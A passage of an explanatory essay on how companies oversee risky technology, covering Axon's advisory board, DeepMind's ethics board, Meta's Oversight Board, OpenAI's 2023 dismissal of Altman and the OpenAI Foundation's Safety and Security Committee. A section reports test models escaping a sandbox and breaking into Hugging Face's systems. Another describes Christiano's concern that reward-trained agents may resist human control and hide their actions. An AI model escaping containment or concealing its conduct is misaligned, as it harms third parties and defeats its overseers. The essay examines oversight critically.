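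Axon's advisers could also explain themselves only because Smith had announced the plan. Their non-disclosure agreements covered unreleased products, and Friedman and colleagues were careful to use only information that Axon had already made public. Axon had agreed to a public report on the vote, but without that agreement or Smith's announcement, nine people could have resigned without being able to say what project they objected to. Confidentiality therefore seriously limits advisory councils at any company whose most dangerous work happens before launch.

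The resignations also left Axon with weaker critics. In September 2022 Axon introduced a new advisory council, led by one of its executive vice presidents. A year later the council had published no reports on Axon's website, the company would not make members available for interviews, and the old board's reports were no longer on the site. A shareholder, the Jubitz Family Foundation, complained that Smith had still not committed to following the new council's advice. The foundation proposed that Axon stop developing the drones, which Axon opposed.

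Axon kept to the board's advice on facial recognition after the board ended, and did not begin testing the technology on police body cameras until December 2025, in Edmonton, Canada. The Daily Herald reported that Smith called the test early-stage field research. Friedman criticised the lack of public debate, but by then he was an outsider whom Axon had not promised to consult.

A resignation also puts pressure on only one company. In July 2026, CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reported that schools in three American states would have such drones in the coming school year. The drones belong to a system called Campus Guardian Angel, which is not an Axon product. They can also smash windows and ram an attacker, according to *Three US states to deploy 60mph drones armed with pepper spray* (Tyson, 2026). By October, remote pilots could launch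 them at Deltona High School in Florida, where they are meant to reach an attacker within 15 seconds, according to *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026). Pepper spray is a different weapon from a Taser, but many of the board's worries about armed drones and cameras in schools apply to both.

Ryan Calo, a law professor and one of the nine who resigned, told The Markup that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". A company can also give its overseers formal power so that they don't have to rely on resigning. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, can halt a model's release.

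### DeepMind's search for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted legal control over their most powerful technology. They expected this to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Google bought the London company in 2014. According to the technology site 9to5Google, which drew on an investigation in the magazine *1843*, the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The agreement gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI DeepMind created.

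On paper, the board had extraordinary power because it could have kept Google from using any AGI that DeepMind built, which would have been the subsidiary's most valuable product. But the board's membership was secret, so outsiders couldn't tell who had appointed or paid its members, or what they saw. All three of DeepMind's founders were rumoured to be members, in which case they would have been judging their own work. The board's power also depended on someone deciding that AGI had arrived, which Google would have had a strong incentive to dispute.

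DeepMind's managers later sought more independence for the whole company. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spin-off and a legal structure used by nonprofits among their proposals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021.

DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff the news on a video call. He also said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Fudzilla (2021). Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder, was already a member, but he had moved to Google. DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, was about to join.

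The first serious disagreement was about DeepMind's independence, and Google won. DeepMind had little to bargain with after the sale because it relied on Google for money and computing power. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, which took it further from being the separate company DeepMind's managers had wanted.

Internal review can still be useful. *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* credits a separate DeepMind committee with a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Insiders can understand a project much better than outsiders who visit twice a year. But they work for the managers whose plans they review, so it is harder for them to reject something the company badly wants.

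### Meta's Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg, who controls Meta, wanted a kind of supreme court for difficult decisions about what people may post. In September 2019 the company, then called Facebook, published a charter for an Oversight Board that could overrule him on such questions, according to AFP's *Zuckerberg* (2019). A user who loses an appeal to the company can take the case to the board, and so can someone who wants another person's post removed. Unlike most proxies, the board can hear complaints from some of the people it protects.

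Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, and another $150 million in 2022, so that its managers would not control the pay of Oversight Board members. The trust also pays the board's staff. Meta can't take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it can decide not to give any more. It also appointed the trustees and chose the first four co-chairs, then worked with them to select the other early members. Trustees can remove a member for breaking the board's code of conduct, but not for a decision about content.

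Meta must carry out the Oversight Board's rulings to restore or remove particular posts unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations about Meta's wider rules are advisory, but the company must respond to them publicly. In one of its first rulings, in January 2021, the board ordered the company to restore a French post about an unproven COVID-19 treatment. The company did so but rejected the board's recommendation to deal less severely with such posts during the pandemic.

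The board also depends on Meta for information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven.

In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with community notes, which users write and rate. Meta also relaxed its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender. The Oversight Board's binding power did not cover these decisions, which affected far more posts than it could ever review. In April, when the changes were already in force, the board criticised Meta for announcing them hastily and outside its usual process, and asked it to assess their effects on human rights.

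Meta's board did not resign as a body, although Meta had treated it much as Axon treated its advisers. Its members had more to lose by leaving than Axon's advisers did, because they could still order Meta to restore or remove posts, and users would have lost an independent appeal. Such power can make a board's threat to resign less believable.

Meta later asked the board about expanding community notes to other countries. In an opinion in early 2026, the board warned that the notes could contribute to harm in repressive countries and during tense elections and conflicts. On 9 September, Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries as a step towards replacing professional fact-checking there (AFP, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, The Straits Times, 2026).

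The co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) replied the next day. They welcomed Meta's decision to test the notes before a wider launch, as they had recommended. But Meta had not yet sent the first report they had asked for, on how it would judge the risks in each country. Meta had also told the board that notes and fact-checking served different purposes, yet it was now preparing to replace fact-checking with notes. The board could point out the contradiction but could not make Meta keep the fact-checkers.

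In October 2026 the board criticised Meta again, for removing posts linked to the American "No Kings" protest movement and an election in Brazil. Meta blamed technical glitches (Combs, 2026, *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*). Cases like these suit the board because it can order Meta to restore a post. That remedy is much less useful if the protest or election is already over, and it has no equivalent for a product whose harm can't be undone.

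## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave its guardian body far more power than Google, Axon or Meta gave theirs. Until the company restructured in October 2025, the board of a charity controlled the business and could dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman. By the end of 21 November he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

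### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity in 2015 because they wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) to benefit all of humanity and thought a charity would pursue this most effectively, according to a letter from OpenAI (2025) to California's attorney general. The charity's legal purpose excludes "the private gain of any person", according to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign to keep the charity in control.

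OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of that project succeeding within two years. A board that answered to shareholders would find this promise very hard to keep. The Charter does not mention future people separately, so the directors had to decide how much weight to give them.

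By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. It created a company, OpenAI LP, that could take investors' money while the charity stayed in control. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company and described its main terms:

- Investors and employees could earn returns only up to a cap, and the charity would own anything above it.
- The company's duty to the Charter came first, even if investors lost their whole stake. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting this, and the paperwork began with a warning in a big purple box.
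- Only a minority of the charity's directors could hold a financial stake in the company at one time.
- If investors' interests might conflict with the mission, only directors without a stake could vote. This rule covered any decision to pay investors or employees.

OpenAI capped returns for the first round of investors at 100 times their investment. It negotiated later caps with each investor, and in 2021 Altman said the multiple was down to single digits, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. The cap limited what investors could take if OpenAI became hugely successful, but it gave them no reason to be patient before then.

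Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later (Kahn, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, 2019). By 2023 it had pledged as much as $13 billion. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), so OpenAI could still have decided not to sell AGI. DeepMind's founders had wanted a similar safeguard from Google.

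The charity's directors elected new directors themselves. No outsider could vote them out, because a nonprofit has no owners. The law professor David Schizer later explained this in court, according to Piedmont Exedra. Members of the public could not sue the directors for neglecting humanity, since that was the job of the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

In 2019 the board had five outside members and three employees. By November 2023 it had three of each. The employees were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside members were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. None of the outside members held shares in OpenAI. They needed a fourth vote to remove Altman, which Sutskever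 provided.

### What Altman told the board

Much of what is known about the directors' reasons comes from Toner's podcast interview in May 2024 and from a trial in 2026. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued the company for abandoning its charitable mission. A jury rejected his case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but former directors and executives had to testify under oath.

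In the podcast, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board for years and sometimes "outright lying" to it. She said the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter, according to Fortune (2024). She also said that Altman had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes and had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She said that after she published a paper criticising OpenAI, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

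Altman disagreed with her account, and *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* gives his side of several claims. He called ChatGPT a low-key research release, built on a model that had been available for about eight months. When some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI said it had put the fund in Altman's name to save time and that he had no financial interest in it. The post found the claim that Altman lied to try to remove Toner serious if true, but supported only by Toner and anonymous sources.

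The trial added some evidence for Toner's side. According to trial notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), Shivon Zilis, a former director called by Musk's lawyers, said the entire board had expressed "extreme concern" about the ChatGPT launch. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered no when a lawyer asked whether Altman's statement was true.

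Sutskever had spent a year collecting evidence of what he saw as Altman's dishonesty, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He confirmed in his deposition that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). Murati reportedly supplied much of the material. In October 2023, two executives showed the board screenshots and said they could not trust Altman, according to Gizmodo. The directors kept their plans secret because, according to Toner, they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them.

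### From Friday to Tuesday

On Thursday 16 November, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the document that dismissed Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They announced the dismissal on Friday. OpenAI (2023) stated that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job, but gave no examples.

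The directors made Murati interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as board chair but expected him to stay at the company. He quit the same day, and so did three others, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

Altman's supporters spent the weekend trying to reverse the decision. OpenAI's executives suggested that the directors resign, and Altman came back to the office on Sunday 19 November. McCauley later testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati, who was trying to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. They said they stood by Altman's dismissal as the only way to defend OpenAI's mission, but still gave no examples of what he had done.

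On Sunday, Microsoft promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them at a new research subsidiary. It had strong reasons to keep the group together, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made the company rely heavily on OpenAI's research. Nadella described this in court as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", according to GeekWire.

On Monday 20 November employees published a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" (InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*). About 500 people signed at first, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon (Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*, 2023). By the end of the day 747 of the 770 staff had signed,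 or 97 per cent (The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023).

Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, after apologising publicly for his part in the dismissal. Some investors were exploring legal action to force the board to reverse its decision. The three outside directors still had not given in by Monday night.

Many employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. The buyers, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, planned to spend up to $1 billion, possibly more. If employees had been the only sellers and had split $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million.

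Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. The new board would consist of Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first. The Information reported that the share sale would go ahead after all, and OpenAI completed it in February 2024 (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation*, 2024). In messages to the staff, Altman and Taylor announced that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost any employees.

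### The review by WilmerHale

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

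According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the old board had given its real reasons on 17 November and had the authority to dismiss Altman. But it also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without letting Altman respond. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

That phrase is less favourable to Altman than it may sound, since a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. OpenAI has not published the full report, so outsiders cannot check what the summary left out. Zilis told the court that this was her greatest worry about the aftermath. The new directors, who had read the findings, unanimously backed Altman and returned him to the board. They also elected three more directors, adopted a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline.

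Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones who had left. When OpenAI announced the three additions to the board, it stressed their experience of leading large organisations and dealing with regulators. The board still elected its own members, so nobody outside it could require a different mix of directors.

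### Did investors defeat humanity's proxy?

Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the causes are still in dispute three years later. The harshest reading is that investors and employees removed humanity's proxy because it threatened their money. Quite a lot of evidence supports this. Thrive was leading the purchase of employees' shares while working to bring Altman back. Microsoft had no vote on the nonprofit's board, but it made the staff's threat to leave credible and gained a board observer after the crisis.

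Microsoft also helped shape the new board. Nadella testified that he and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors. They vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*, although Nadella described their input as suggestions. Zilis recalled him saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she found terrifying. Her alarm is understandable, although she was a witness for Musk, who wanted to show that OpenAI had sold out its mission.

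The old board did not give in completely, however. Taylor and Summers said that it had asked them to serve, and D'Angelo stayed on. Altman had to wait almost four months to rejoin the board.

It is also hard to tell how many employees signed the letter to protect their money. They did not have to give their reasons, and Microsoft's offer made signing much less risky. Some had reasons connected with the mission. Campbell told the jury that she signed because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, where she expected less attention to safety. The board also had not decided to stop a dangerous model, so the investors did not overrule a decision of that kind.

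### A dispute about honesty

On another reading, the directors had fallen out with a chief executive and explained themselves badly, and were not acting as humanity's proxy. WilmerHale's findings are the main evidence for this view. Murati called her concerns about Altman "completely management related", and Toner described a pattern of behaviour rather than one dangerous decision.

Honesty and safety seem closely connected, though, because a board cannot judge whether a model is safe if it doesn't believe what the chief executive tells it about the safety checks. Toner said that Altman had misinformed the directors about those checks. Murati's testimony about the skipped review suggests that the problem extended beyond the boardroom. McCauley said that the board had "real doubts" about trusting Altman at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher. Even if the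 directors had no particular product in mind, they may have been trying to protect their ability to stop one later.

The complaint that the directors explained themselves badly is much harder to answer. Nadella told the court that he never got "a specific answer" about why they had dismissed Altman, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. He called the attempt "amateur city". Nadella had a large financial interest in Altman's return, but Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also said that his colleagues had rushed and lacked experience, and he criticised the legal advice they had accepted.

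The directors had counted on Murati to make the decision to dismiss Altman look legitimate. Toner testified that Murati instead wanted the board to provide that legitimacy, and was "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her own part in the decision. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own position would help decide it.

A fuller explanation would have given employees something to judge and might have won some of them over. But it might not have been enough. Murati and Sutskever had supplied many of the allegations and knew them better than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter.

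### Legal power without support

The directors probably backed down because they had the legal power to dismiss Altman but almost no support for using it. Their authority did not change between the Friday they dismissed him and the following Tuesday. WilmerHale later confirmed that they had acted within it, and no court had overruled them. They could have stayed in office with Shear as chief executive, but nearly everyone who knew how to build OpenAI's models might have left.

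Murati testified that OpenAI had been at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Nadella also feared that employees would leave in large numbers, according to The American Bazaar. If they had gone to Microsoft, the Charter would no longer have governed their work, and the charity could not have stopped them from releasing a dangerous model there. A director who cared only about humanity could therefore have had good reason to give in, so the outcome is weak evidence that the outside directors lost their nerve or changed their minds about Altman.

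Sutskever's reasons for changing sides are harder to determine. Unlike the outside directors, he had a stake in OpenAI when he testified in 2026, worth around $7 billion by his own account (CTech). Employees had also been pressing him to change his position, and he may have wanted to save the company. His testimony does not show which reason mattered most.

Investors' influence fits this explanation too. Investors had accepted, in the agreements with the purple boxes, that they might lose everything for the sake of the mission, but those agreements could not stop Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's employees. The conflict-of-interest rule kept people with a stake from voting on payouts but did not constrain people who could leave and take the company's expertise with them.

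### Who can threaten to leave

OpenAI's employees had no seats on the board, yet they had more influence over it in one weekend than German worker directors have when all ten shareholder directors vote against them. This was partly because OpenAI's employees were very hard to replace, and because a rich partner was ready to hire them together and had computers they could use. Factory workers can strike, but they usually can't move to another company as a group and keep making the same product.

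Employees' ability to leave can be a useful check on a reckless or incompetent board, and many of the signatories thought OpenAI had one. In principle, employees could also threaten to leave to stop managers from releasing an unsafe model. But a large share of the staff would have to agree, and a few safety researchers have much less influence on their own. At the end of 2024, OpenAI told Campbell that it was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and another team that worked on keeping AI under human control. Managers offered the researchers a chance to find other jobs in the company. Campbell and about half of her team left, and OpenAI still dissolved both teams.

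## The OpenAI Foundation since the 2025 restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to free its business from the charity's control. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, while the charity would hire staff and fund work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain points out that the charity would have had no more power over the corporation than any other minority shareholder.

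OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit that operates in California, so the attorneys general of both states could challenge its restructuring plan on the public's behalf. Delaware's Kathy Jennings reviewed the plan for more than a year and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from Jennings and California's Rob Bonta, OpenAI agreed in 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation.

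### The terms

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General's Office (2025) lists the conditions in detail, and Delaware obtained nearly the same ones. The most important are:

- The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N. As long as it keeps them, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
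- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- The SSC's chair may not be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. Within a year, at least one other Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
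- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.
- The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a serious cut in its Class N rights.

Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation decide for themselves how to weigh shareholders against everyone else, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. OpenAI's directors don't have that freedom in decisions about safety and security. Like a judge under Britain's Variation of Trusts Act, they may not accept harm to the people they protect in exchange for a larger gain to someone else. The Foundation is also a shareholder, so the value of its shares should not count as a reason to release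 a model either.

Shareholders other than the Foundation kept some power over the board. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that a two-thirds shareholder vote can remove a director, although the other shareholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation owned 26 per cent of the shares when the restructuring closed. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation opposed a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90 per cent of their own votes to succeed. Even if they removed a director for putting the mission first, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so they could not install someone who put profits first.

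Under the notice rule, if the Foundation's board agreed to weaken its own Class N rights, the attorney general would have three weeks to study the change and decide whether to go to court, but no veto. The Foundation would have to pay for any experts the attorney general hired.

### What the charity lost

The restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. Under the old structure, an early investor who put in $10 million, with returns capped at 100 times that amount, could have kept up to $1 billion. If the stake grew to $3 billion, the other $2 billion would have gone to the charity. The investor could now keep the whole $3 billion.

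In return, the Foundation received its 26 per cent stake, then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The charity's earlier direct stake was only about 2 per cent, so the Foundation may well be better off if OpenAI is merely very successful. The cap was meant for the case in which AGI produced enormous profits, and it would have mattered most then. Not For Private Gain could not calculate the full loss because OpenAI had not disclosed the size of the warrant or the details of the caps.

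The Foundation lost its special right to govern AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology no longer exclude AGI. The Foundation can now influence the use of AGI only through the company's directors and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

The mission used to come before profit in every decision the company made, but now it does so only in decisions about safety and security. A decision to lobby against a safety law, for example, might not count as one of these, and the directors could then give weight to what the law would cost shareholders.

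### Two formally requested delays

Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the SSC, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial in May 2026. He said the committee had twice formally requested a model's delay and had delayed others by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), which counts the testimony as evidence that OpenAI is complying with this part of the agreement.

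The two delays Kolter described are the best public evidence that the SSC has real power. By comparison, Axon's advisers voted against a product and the company announced it anyway. But Kolter's testimony does not include the dates of the delays or the reasons for them. The committee existed before the restructuring, so one or both may have happened under the old structure.

The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because OpenAI's managers may accept the committee's authority, or the requests may have required very little of them. The SSC had apparently not yet needed to stop a release that the managers were determined to make.

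### The July containment failure

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late June its staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". OpenAI was not running its monitors for the models' reasoning on these tests. About a week after the attack, once Hugging Face had made it public, OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

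Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier warning signs or whether the committee took part in any of these decisions. OpenAI said that the SSC would oversee its investigation, but that doesn't show that the committee had a chance to prevent the incident.

The SSC is best known for its power to halt a release, but these models had not been released. Under the memorandum, it can also oversee the "development and deployment" of models and require measures to reduce risk, so it could probably have ordered the tests to stop. Its exact powers are uncertain because OpenAI has not published the board resolution and the contract that define them.

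More basically, the committee can't stop something it doesn't know about. Kolter has a right to everything the company's board regularly receives, and to anything else it receives on AI safety and security. This right doesn't cover problems that managers haven't reported to the board. Israel's commissioner for future generations had a stronger right, because he could demand documents directly from the bodies he monitored.

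OpenAI's written safety rules do not yet reflect its new structure. Its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it decides whether a model is safe, dates from April 2025 and doesn't mention the SSC's power to halt a release. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European rules. California can fine OpenAI up to $1 million for each violation of the new framework. That framework largely covers models that OpenAI offers to outsiders and contains less about models still inside the company, such as the ones that escaped.

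### The pauses of August and September

In August OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached a critical level of skill in cyberattacks. On 18 August it announced that it would slow model training while it improved security. It paused many training and testing jobs that did not meet the new standard, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed the assessment. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level.

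Within weeks, OpenAI paused a second time. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the changes it made afterwards, including cutting off live internet access during frontier training. During the pause, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that OpenAI would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

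The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI can interrupt its most valuable work for safety reasons, but weak evidence of the Foundation's power, because the company's managers can order a pause themselves. The managers also had their own reasons to stop, since they had just suffered an embarrassing security failure, which California was formally investigating by September. A clearer test would be a case where the SSC stopped work the managers wanted to continue.

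Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for slowing down in August but criticises it for not specifying safeguards sooner. The Preparedness Framework was supposed to set them out before any model became this capable, but OpenAI had to design them after Astra had already reached that point.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the SSC. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent in the next year and 15 per cent in the next three years. He described these figures as rough statements of belief.

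He worries that AI systems may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, so that each generation speeds up the development of the next. He thinks this could produce superintelligent systems within months. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as possible, which may lead the agents to resist human control and hide what they are doing. If the two problems arrive together, he expects people to lose control permanently and thinks most people could die.

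Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He said that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify.

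The appointment met the memorandum's requirement for a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board, about six weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment of the deal's first year, suggests that it was a public relations move during the uproar over Hugging Face. The timing makes that plausible, but a company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen a less alarming safety expert. OpenAI now has an overseer who has publicly given numerical estimates of the danger.

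Christiano's appointment is close to Mansbridge's selection model, except that humanity had no part in choosing him. The Foundation's board still elects its own members, and nearly all of them also sit on the board of the company he is supposed to help oversee.

### Nine people on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Christiano. If the Foundation considered removing the company's directors, most of the voters would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves or their fellow board members.

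Kolter and Christiano would need the votes of four of the other nine directors to reach a majority of six. In November 2023, the three outside directors needed only one more vote to dismiss Altman. The Foundation now has clearer legal powers over safety than the old board had, but its directors with no seat at the company are much further from a majority.

Many directors also have business ties to OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten directors in office before Christiano joined as having commercial interests in the company or its market. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's Quora is a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run financial companies that buy OpenAI's services. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets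 the company's board decide which relationships are serious enough to count against independence.

The *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman, D'Angelo and Brockman held shares in the chip company Cerebras. Cerebras and OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract about two months after the memorandum. A director with shares in a supplier can gain from OpenAI's rapid growth without owning any part of OpenAI.

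The *Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. This seems fair, although some of the blame belongs to the attorneys general, who asked for only two separate directors. The overlap also has a benefit, because directors who sit on both boards know the business well, whereas Meta's Oversight Board has had to ask the company for information and has sometimes not received it. The power to halt a model belongs to the SSC, whose chair must come from outside the company's board. The overlap would do the most damage if the SSC needed the full Foundation board's support for an unpopular decision, or if that board wanted to change the committee's members.

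### A rich foundation with few staff

The Foundation hired its first full-time employees in March 2026. By September it still had no chief executive and no publicly known staff to oversee the company, according to Not For Private Gain. The SSC consists of part-time directors, who must judge the work of one of the world's leading AI developers.

The agreement lets the Foundation demand staff and technology from the company for free, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision about what it needs. If the SSC has no analysts of its own, the most likely explanation is that the Foundation's directors have not insisted on them. Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial suggests why. He described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation's website gives a similar impression, with grant programmes at the centre of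 its home page.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would work inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Their findings could partly make up for the SSC's lack of staff if the committee sees them in time to act.

The Foundation's oversight staff is surprisingly small given its wealth. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, which made the Foundation's stake worth roughly $190 billion to $220 billion, depending on how many new shares the company had issued. OpenAI said that month that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, partly towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. A private foundation with the same assets would have to spend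 about 5 per cent of them each year, or more than $9 billion.

The stake also gives the Foundation a financial reason to avoid delays. If halting a model reduced OpenAI's value by 1 per cent, the Foundation would lose about $2 billion on paper, twice what it planned to spend in the year. The warrant adds to this incentive because it pays only if the company grows enough before a deadline. Not For Private Gain warned in 2025 that this could bias the SSC's decisions about releases.

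The mission-only rule forbids the directors from considering a loss to the Foundation in safety decisions. But the Foundation's money pays for medical research, so a director could easily see that loss as a loss to humanity. The rule doesn't make clear whether a director may consider it on the grounds that curing diseases is part of the mission.

### The missing annual report

The memorandum requires the company to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. OpenAI had not published a report by early September 2026, and none seems to have appeared by early December, more than a year after the restructuring. The public therefore still has no official yearly account of what the SSC has done.

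Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to explain in its first report how the SSC has used its authority, what resources it has, and when it learned of the incidents that led to the Hugging Face attack. It also wants OpenAI to define "safety and security", since that phrase determines when the directors must ignore shareholders. Another request concerns the Charter, which the company had to adopt under the memorandum. OpenAI has given little sign of how it would keep the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to building AGI.

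Some of this information could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses, so a report might reasonably leave out details. Dates, the number of delays and the size of the SSC's staff would be much less sensitive. Without them, it is hard to apply Christiano's own standard that outsiders should judge AI companies by what they can verify.

### The attorneys general as enforcers

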